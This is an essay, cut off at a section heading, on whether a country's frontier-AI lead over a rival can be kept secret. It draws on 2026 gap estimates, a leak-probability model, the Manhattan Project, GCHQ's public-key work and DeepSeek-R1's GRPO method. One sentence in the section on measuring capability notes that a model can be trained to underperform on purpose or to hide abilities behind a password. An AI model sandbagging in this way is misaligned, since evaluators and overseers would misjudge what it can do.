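# Can a national lead in frontier AI be kept secret?

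## What a national AI lead consists of and what hiding it would mean

A national lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is how far one country's best AI models are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. In 2026 the United States leads and China is the nearest rival. The lead concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A single frontier model can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and search computer networks for weaknesses, whereas most earlier AI systems did one job.

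Frontier laboratories are the companies that build these models. In testimony to a subcommittee of the US Congress, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as frontier laboratories. All five sell products, raise money from investors, lose staff to one another and train their models in very large data centres. CSET told the subcommittee that the government has a national-security interest both in protecting the companies' trade secrets and in knowing what they are building.

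A state could go further and try to hide the lead itself. A rival that does not know how far behind it is has less reason to speed up and less idea of what to steal. But a commercial laboratory has to tell customers what its models can do in order to sell them, which conflicts with the state's interest in secrecy.

### The parts of a lead

A lead consists of compute, algorithms, data and weights. Compute is the chips, power and running time that a laboratory uses to train and run models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Algorithms are the methods that use compute to turn examples into skill. A laboratory's algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better. Data are the examples, which include text and code from the internet and, increasingly, problems with checkable answers for the model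 to practise on. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in a file. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

Compute is arguably the most important of the three inputs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that talent, data and clever methods are useless without enough chips, and that more chips also allow more experiments, which lead to better methods. It cites an analysis projecting that in 2026 the Chinese firm Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American chip designer. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter limits on chip sales to them, so it is hardly a neutral source.

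The followers have nevertheless come close to the leaders with less compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. On Epoch's index of general capability, the two models score 148 and 150. It seems that a rival half a year behind does not need as much compute as the leader used. Better methods had become available in the meantime, and distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one) may account for some of the saving. The length of the lead therefore depends not only on chips but also on things that can leak.

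Some training data cannot leak because everybody already has it. Laboratories in both countries begin by pre-training a model on a huge body of text, and Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they draw on largely the same, mostly Western, internet. The later stage, post-training, needs specialised data that a company must buy or make for itself. Qian cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%. If that is roughly right, the data that a laboratory can keep to itself will have become much more important in under three years. Qian gives less weight to another supposed Chinese advantage, that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, because electricity provides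 compute only if there are advanced chips to use it.

Barnett and Scher (2025) write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the United States would have to secure compute, weights and algorithmic secrets to stay ahead. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, and they consider a race to stay ahead too dangerous to recommend. In May 2025 they judged that laboratories guarded their algorithmic secrets poorly, and possibly their weights too.

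### Existence, level and method

A state that wants to hide its lead has to decide what to keep from rivals: that a project or model exists (secrecy of existence), how capable it is (secrecy of level), or how its makers produced it (secrecy of method).

One of these kinds of secrecy can fail while another holds. When OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April 2026, the model's existence was no longer secret. Its level soon became public too, because anyone who can question a model can test it. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158 on its index, with a margin of error from 155 to 166. But Epoch's table has no figure for the model's training compute, and the weights stay with OpenAI because customers reach the model only through the company's own interface. A laboratory's level can also surprise observers after it has published its methods. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had published papers on its methods,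 yet the level of its R1 model surprised American observers when it was released in January 2025.

A model's level of capability is also harder to measure than a test score suggests. A developer can train a model to underperform on purpose or lock some of its abilities behind a password, and Barnett and Scher add that nobody yet knows how to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Tests can also underrate a model when its developer hides nothing. Since late 2024, laboratories have built models that can spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that many tasks impossible for a model at low effort become possible at high effort. A rival that tests a model only at low effort will therefore underrate it.

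Government testers already see more of what a model can do than customers do. When the British and American testing institutes examined the hacking skills of several models in July 2026, they ran the American closed models with the safeguards switched off, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The versions on sale have those safeguards on, so a foreign buyer who tests one measures only the minimum of what the model can do.

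### How long the lead is now

Most 2026 estimates of the lead fall between four and nine months, and much of the spread comes from what each group chose to test.

The low end comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at an average of four months since January. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while closed models are available only through their developers. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart, so converting points into months is imprecise. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025.

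The gap between open and closed models is a fair estimate of the gap between China and the United States as long as the best Chinese models are open. That seems to have been true in April 2026. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above the 149.1 of Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offers only through its own service. But Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories increasingly keep their best models closed. If they do, the gap between open and closed models will overstate the gap between the countries.

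The gap in hacking skill is similar or somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two Chinese open models with earlier American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the strongest American models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from this about other skills, or assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps that two American models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI tested the newer GLM-5.3 on cyber skills and found a gap of 6 to 7 months.

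The most careful estimate of the gap between the two countries comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI (2026) assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It fits θ for 35 models on 16 sets of tests, which puts old and new models on one scale. The lag is the time since American models reached the capability the Chinese model has now. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

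DeepSeek's own results put the lag at about two months. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the tests. CAISI chose its tests before it had results and included some that are not public, which developers cannot train for. On one of these, a set of programming tasks that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An online forum post, *how far behind are open models*, similarly suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though its writers call their data imperfect.

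Later evidence is mixed. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave no gap in months, but the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had reached a record low. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), it found the best Chinese model only 3% behind on a public test called LiveBench, with 81.1 points against 83.4. However, a percentage gap in test scores does not convert into months, and it tends to shrink as all the models approach the top of the scale. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described the gap as growing to as much as nine months because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation,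 but it based this on news reports rather than measurement. Four to eight months is a reasonable working range.

All of these figures compare models that outsiders can use, or at least test, so they leave out both sides' unreleased models. The true lead is longer than the measured one if American laboratories have much stronger models in-house, and shorter if Chinese laboratories do.

### How long a secret has to last

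Suppose a country has a six-month lead and its method leaks after two months. A rival that would have needed six months to catch up alone could then save up to four. If the method leaks after seven months, the leader loses very little, because the rival already has a comparable model. A longer-lasting secret is therefore worth more, up to about the length of the lead, and keeping it longer adds little. The same holds for keeping the model's capability level secret, since a rival that has caught up can learn from its own model what is possible.

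AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the strongest closed models can repair weaknesses before similar hacking skill is free to download. A model's existence would have to stay secret for longer than the gap, because the secret must also cover the time it takes to build and train the model. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with stricter policy, which would be worth far more than a four-month lead but would have to stay hidden for three to six times as long.

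A small formula makes the difficulty visible. Suppose that a secret can get out through several channels, and that channel *i* exposes it in any given month with probability *pᵢ*. The chance that this channel stays quiet for one month is 1 − *pᵢ*. If the channels are independent, the chance that all of them stay quiet is the product of these terms, and the chance that they do so for *T* months running is

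S(T) = ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^T

A secret AI lead could be exposed through departing staff, foreign spies, documents for investors, visible building sites, and the model's own answers. If each of these five channels had a 3% chance of exposing the secret in a month, a number invented for illustration, the secret would have about an 86% chance of surviving any one month (0.97⁵) and about a 16% chance of surviving twelve (0.97⁶⁰). Each channel looks safe by itself, since one channel alone would leave a 69% chance after a year. For a 90% chance of lasting the year, the monthly risk from each of the five would have to fall below 0.2%.

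In practice, leak channels are not independent. One disgruntled engineer might talk to a reporter and a foreign intelligence service in the same week, and when leaks coincide, fewer months have a leak. The table keeps each of the five channels at 3% and varies only how much their leaks overlap within a month.

| Months | Leaks never coincide | Channels independent | Leaks always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
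| 4 | 52% | 54% | 89% |
| 8 | 27% | 30% | 78% |
| 12 | 14% | 16% | 69% |
| 24 | 2% | 3% | 48% |

Independence is thus close to the worst case, and a state whose secret could really leak in only one way would do much better than the formula predicts. The other simplifications make secrecy look easier than it is. The formula treats a secret as either fully kept or fully lost, whereas a method usually gets out in pieces. It also holds the monthly chances constant, although more people learn of a project as it grows, and rumours prompt reporters and intelligence services to investigate. For existence and level, a product launch sets one of the *pᵢ* to 1, which reduces the chance of secrecy to zero from that month on.

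## Two earlier state secrets: the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

States have tried to keep technical leads secret before, and the records of two such attempts are now largely open. The first is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. People who want the state to run AI development often take it as their model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a commission of the US Congress called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental work). The second attempt began in the early 1970s, when mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects payments on the internet. GCHQ kept the discovery classified until 1997.

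### How physicists censored themselves

Physicists began hiding their work on fission before any government asked them to. Fission, which scientists in Germany and Scandinavia discovered in the winter of 1938–39, is the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei. If each split released two or more new neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might power an electricity plant or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters, cables and interviews. In 1935 Szilard was already proposing that physicists in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

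Hardly anyone agreed. When Szilard raised the matter in early 1939 with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March, experiments by both men showed that each fission releases about two neutrons. Szilard asked again, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask *Physical Review* to delay their papers.

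Niels Bohr, one of the most respected physicists of the time, objected to secrecy. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be nearly impossible to keep important results from military experts when the subject was already public. Edward Teller, who was helping Szilard, recalled that Bohr also insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Bohr still went along with the attempt and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results.

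The plan now depended on Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing the same experiments. On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would not print them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Joliot refused within a week. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from August 1945, attributes the refusal to a single letter that an American group had already sent to *Physical Review*. Weart, who had the French papers, found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia physics. He also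 shared Bohr's view that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

In April the Paris group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both governments began to support research. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a study of Szilard's campaign, his efforts probably slowed the German project but may have mattered little, since that project fell far behind for other reasons. Even if Joliot had agreed to secrecy, the Soviet Union would soon have had its own figure, because Georgy Flyorov and Lev Rusinov measured the number of neutrons themselves in Leningrad within days of the Paris group.

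Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had changed people's minds. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to keep it back. German physicists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee that read fission papers before journals printed them. Within weeks it had stopped nearly all sensitive publication in the United States, without government involvement.

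### The army's secret

The US Army took over bomb development in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. His main method of secrecy was compartmentalization, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. The army also built closed towns around its sites. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Workers at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, an artificial element that also works in a bomb. Scientists designed the weapons at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where censors read the mail. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters across the country not to mention atomic energy.

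When President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he said the project had cost two billion dollars and had employed as many as 125,000 people during construction. Few of them knew what they were making. Truman had been vice president since January, but he learned the details only after he became president in April.

The formula from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much compartments helped. Suppose each of the 125,000 people had an independent one-in-a-million chance, again an invented number, of exposing the project in any month. The project would have an 88% chance of staying secret for one month but only about a 1% chance of staying secret for three years. If only 1,000 people understood enough to expose anything, the three-year chance would rise to about 96%.

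Compartmentalization limits how much most people on a project can leak, but it does much less to prevent leaks by the few who know a lot. Los Alamos was the weak point because Groves allowed its scientists to discuss problems across divisions to solve them faster. At least three people there passed information to the Soviet Union. The project's size also made secrecy harder. Before the war, Bohr had said that building a bomb would require turning the whole country into a factory. According to Teller, when Bohr later saw Los Alamos, he remarked that the Americans had done just that.

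### What Moscow knew

Soviet intelligence learned of the Allied work before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which summarises research by the Stanford historian David Holloway. American security could not have prevented this leak, because it came from an ally. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, also dates the first reports of large British and American efforts to shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

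Flyorov reached the same conclusion in 1942 without any spies. Then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, he looked through American physics journals for new work on fission and found none. Fission had been among the most active subjects in physics in 1939 and early 1940, so it was hardly plausible that every American group had lost interest at once. More likely, the Americans had classified the subject, probably because they were working on a bomb. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported in *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. The bookseller and science writer Ptak notes that the lack of any American response to that discovery also helped convince the Soviets.

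Breit's committee had thus hidden the method but revealed that the work existed. If American physicists had kept publishing harmless fission papers at the old rate, Flyorov would have had less to notice, but someone would have had to write those papers and make sure that none of them gave anything away. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how far it had got or how the Americans planned to make the bomb.

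Flyorov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, urging him to restart nuclear research. It is not clear that the letter alone would have made a difference, according to a review of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books. Stalin also had intelligence reports. He authorised a project that September, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, and the work started on a small scale.

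The Soviets learned the method mostly from spies inside Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, gave them key information about implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze nuclear material until a chain reaction takes off. He also gave them a sketch of the American bomb showing its components and important dimensions. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was still a teenager when he arrived at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same design, so Moscow could check one source against the other. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but the public did not learn about Hall until the mid-1990s, when the US government released Soviet messages that its codebreakers had read.

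By early 1945 Soviet intelligence had a clear general picture of the Manhattan Project, as Holloway writes in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Yet the Soviet leadership had done surprisingly little with this knowledge. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet project, was still pleading with the secret-police chief, Lavrenti Beria, for more support, according to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*, a collection of Soviet documents. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and its leaders had no proof that a bomb would work. Hiroshima gave them that proof, and within two weeks Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb a high industrial priority.

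The Americans hid the existence of the project from their own public until August 1945, but Moscow had known of the Allied effort for almost four years and had much of the method by that summer. Moscow was less sure of the level the Americans had reached, because even good reports about an untested weapon left room for doubt until the weapon exploded. Seeing the result seems to have made the Soviet Union hurry far more than knowing about the project had.

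The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, ended the American lead 49 months after the first American test. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies probably saved it two or three years. They could not save more time because a bomb design is useless without plutonium. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, struggled to make graphite pure enough for its reactors, and had no plutonium metal until 1949. A rival that steals an algorithmic secret in AI but lacks chips is in a similar position.

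The Soviet Union hid its bomb program from the United States better than the United States had hidden its own from the Soviets. In the late 1940s the Americans had very little information about Soviet progress, and their estimates of when a Soviet bomb would arrive varied widely, according to Holloway (1996). They therefore did not know how long their lead would last.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

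The British secret fit in a few short papers. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Armed forces needed huge numbers of keys, and Ellis calls managing them a headache in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, his account of the work. He adds that everyone, himself included, thought secure communication was obviously impossible without some shared secret.

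James Ellis believed that secret communication required a shared key until he read a wartime Bell Telephone report on secure speech. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had added. He needed no key from the caller because he took part in the scrambling. Ellis asked whether the same could work for written messages, and one night in bed he proved that in principle it could.

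Ellis's proof, written up inside GCHQ in January 1970, uses three enormous look-up tables that anyone may own. The recipient picks a random number *k*, looks it up in the first table, and sends the result, *x*, to the sender. The sender looks up *x* together with the message in the second table and sends back the entry, *z*. The recipient then looks up *z* together with *k* in the third table and reads off the message. An eavesdropper who has all three tables and sees *x* and *z* still cannot work backwards from *x* to *k* if the first table is large and random enough. It is as if the recipient hands out open padlocks and keeps the only key. The tables would be impossibly large in practice, so Ellis had shown only that a solution could exist.

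Clifford Cocks found a practical method of public-key encryption in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender treats the message as a number M, raises it to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover M, but an eavesdropper would have to work out P and Q from N. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product.

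Malcolm Williamson added other methods starting in 1974. The simplest lets two strangers agree on a secret key in public. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. One privately chooses 5, computes 3⁵ = 243, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is also 5. The other privately chooses 7, computes 3⁷ = 2,187, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 11. The first then raises 11 to the power 5, and the second raises 5 to the power 7. When they divide by 17, both get the remainder 10, which is their key. An eavesdropper who has seen 3, 17, 5 and 11 still has to find one of the private numbers, which is easy here but infeasible when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

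None of this required a factory or a closed town, and the secret held well. But Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in California without knowing of it, published the general idea in June 1976 and a working key exchange in November. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in April 1977 with RSA, named after their initials. Ellis describes Cocks's method as a special case of RSA.

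| Discovery | Inside GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method based on multiplying primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange by powers | August 1976 (written up) | November 1976 | at least 3 months |

The last lead was longer than the table suggests, because Williamson had the idea well before he wrote it up. But the agencies misjudged how close the outsiders were. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. A month later they had made it work, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) history. By 15 October an NSA official had written a memorandum concluding that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for the idea, was no longer a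 secret.

The outsiders also moved faster. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's practical method, while outside researchers took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. This comparison somewhat overstates the outsiders' speed, since Diffie and Hellman had been thinking about the problem before they published. But Ellis admits that his number theory was weak and that he had to leave practical methods to others, and a classified project has few other people who can work on them.

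GCHQ gained little from its head start in public-key cryptography. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) argues that the agency had the mathematics but never understood its significance, because soldiers receive keys through a chain of command and rarely need to write to strangers. Schneier goes too far in saying that the British did not see the idea as a way to manage keys, since Ellis began with that problem. But he is right that the first military device to use public keys appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics had developed the technology. Ellis later told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did", according to Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019).

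By 1982 there was a rumour that GCHQ had invented public-key cryptography first. That year Diffie persuaded Ellis to meet him in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based. In a pub there, Diffie asked how Ellis had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis replied that Diffie had invented it, and asked who had said otherwise. So someone had talked, though Ellis would not confirm that GCHQ was first.

GCHQ published Ellis's history in December 1997, weeks after his death and 21 years after the secret had lost its value. Most of the evidence that GCHQ invented public-key cryptography comes from GCHQ itself, which stood to gain credit. But the 1976 NSA memorandum cites a classified paper that Williamson wrote in 1974. Diffie also accepts that GCHQ invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

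### Why a secret idea does not guarantee a lead

The atomic bomb secret leaked because the project was too large and involved too many people, but the American lead lasted four years because a rival had to build its own industry. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret because the work needed only a few people and some paper, but a rival could catch up with just as little. A lead in frontier AI depends on both compute, which needs buildings and power stations as the bomb did, and algorithmic secrets, which can be as short as a page of mathematics.

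Independent rediscovery is also a different kind of risk from a leak. In the formula from the previous section, it adds a channel with its own monthly probability, which guards, fences and background checks cannot reduce. That probability rises when outsiders face the same problem and have the same tools. According to Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, Diffie and Hellman opened their November 1976 paper by explaining that cheap digital hardware had made cryptography affordable for cash dispensers and computer terminals, which created a need for new ways to handle keys. People outside GCHQ could see that need.

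How long a secret lasts also depends on how many people are looking for the same idea. Only a handful of academics worked on cryptography in the mid-1970s, yet they matched Cocks in three years and five months. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the number of groups searching, which is a crude assumption, ten times as many groups would have matched him in about four months. The current American lead in AI is at least that long, and many more than a handful of groups are working on how to train better models.

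## DeepSeek-R1: a surprise despite published papers

In September 2024 OpenAI had a training method that many of those groups wanted. On 12 September it released o1-preview, an early version of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, with one attempt at each problem, the full o1 solved 74% of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question test for the strongest American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% on average.

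OpenAI told competitors quite a lot about how it had done this. It had used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to improve the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes before answering. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose steadily with the computing power used for this training and with the time the model spent on each problem. But it did not describe the training algorithm, and it showed users only a model-written summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI said it hid the full text because it wanted to check unedited reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating someone, and it also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Programmers who used the model paid for the hidden text without seeing it, which Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

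o1's existence and performance were public, but its method was secret. The announcement still helped rivals, because it showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length and that more computing power improved the result. This gave laboratories that had been unsure about the idea a good reason to use scarce chips on it.

The secret lasted just over four months. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1, and published its method and weights.

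### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek had described R1's central algorithm seven months before o1-preview came out. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a less compute-intensive form of reinforcement learning. GRPO raised the scores of a small model with 7 billion weights, already trained on mathematics, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model also improved on Chinese problems, although the reinforcement learning had used only English ones.

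In November 2024 DeepSeek released a public preview of an early reasoning model, R1-Lite-Preview. In December it released V3, a general model with 671 billion weights, along with a paper describing it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and that the main stage took under two months. It lists GRPO among the methods and says that V3 learned some of its reasoning from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". Anyone who read the report in December therefore knew about R1 weeks before its release.

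The report gave a hint of how capable R1 was. After learning from R1, V3 beat o1-preview on MATH-500, a selection of the same competition problems, even though V3 is not a reasoning model like o1.

### How GRPO works

GRPO trains a model by comparing its answers to the same question with one another. The model first writes a group of answers. A program then gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the answer did than the rest of the group:

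Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers in the group, and *std* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model writes four answers that get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two right answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the two wrong ones get −1. Training then adjusts the weights to make answers like the first and fourth more likely and answers like the second and third less likely.

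The comparison gives a rare success more weight. If only the first of the four answers had been right, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, and the right answer would get an advantage of about +1.73 instead of +1. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because every reward equals the mean. For that reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a later paper that uses a variant of GRPO, trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

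GRPO also limits how far one step can change the model. Let *ρᵢ* be the probability that the new version of the model gives to answer *i*, divided by the probability that the old version gave it. For each answer, training tries to increase

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

where *clip* holds *ρᵢ* between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, an answer with an advantage of +1 adds more to the total until it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and nothing beyond that. A further term penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

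GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and judges each answer against that prediction. The critic is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes a great deal of memory and computing power. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average instead of a critic's prediction. The change can be written in one line and is valuable to a laboratory with few chips.

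### From the algorithm to R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, first applied GRPO to V3 after pre-training, before it had any training in conversation. They showed it no human examples of reasoning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and simple rules rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, its score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, and it had begun checking and correcting its own work, which nobody had explicitly taught it to do.

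This model, R1-Zero, produced output that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team added several rounds of training to make R1. They started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran GRPO again with a reward for keeping to one language, and then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers it had produced itself. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpful and harmless replies.

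DeepSeek reported similar scores for R1 and the December 2024 version of o1 on mathematics and programming puzzles. R1 is weaker on factual knowledge and on some practical coding.

| Test | What it measures | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, easier | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
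| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Coding in several languages | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek ran the tests on its own model but took o1's numbers from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service is hard to use from mainland China. Its researchers removed about six million texts that might have revealed the answers to mathematics tests, but they concede that reworded test questions could have remained. Memorised answers probably explain little of the AIME result, though, since the model scored only 15.6% on that test before reinforcement learning.

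R1 also matched only the best reasoning model available to the public, OpenAI's o1. According to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 75% in late 2024 on a test of abstract reasoning on which GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. The American lead in January was therefore longer than a comparison of R1 with o1 suggests.

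### The reaction of 27 January

Financial markets reacted a week after R1's release. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, cutting its market value by $589 billion, and the Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%. Nvidia's loss was the largest by any company in a single day on the US stock market. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was about $279 billion, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore.

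Investors were asking whether American companies needed to spend so heavily on chips if a Chinese start-up could do nearly as well for a few million dollars. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that Nvidia praised R1 as a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling". Nvidia meant that such models use more computing power when they answer, not only in training. It had an interest in making that point, but the point is fair, since cheaper training need not mean lower demand for chips.

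The alarm spread beyond investors. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes "alarm and confusion" in American policy circles, where many called the release a Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. DeepSeek's competitors held crisis meetings, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. If so, even people working on the same problem had not expected the release.

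### Why the papers had not prepared anyone

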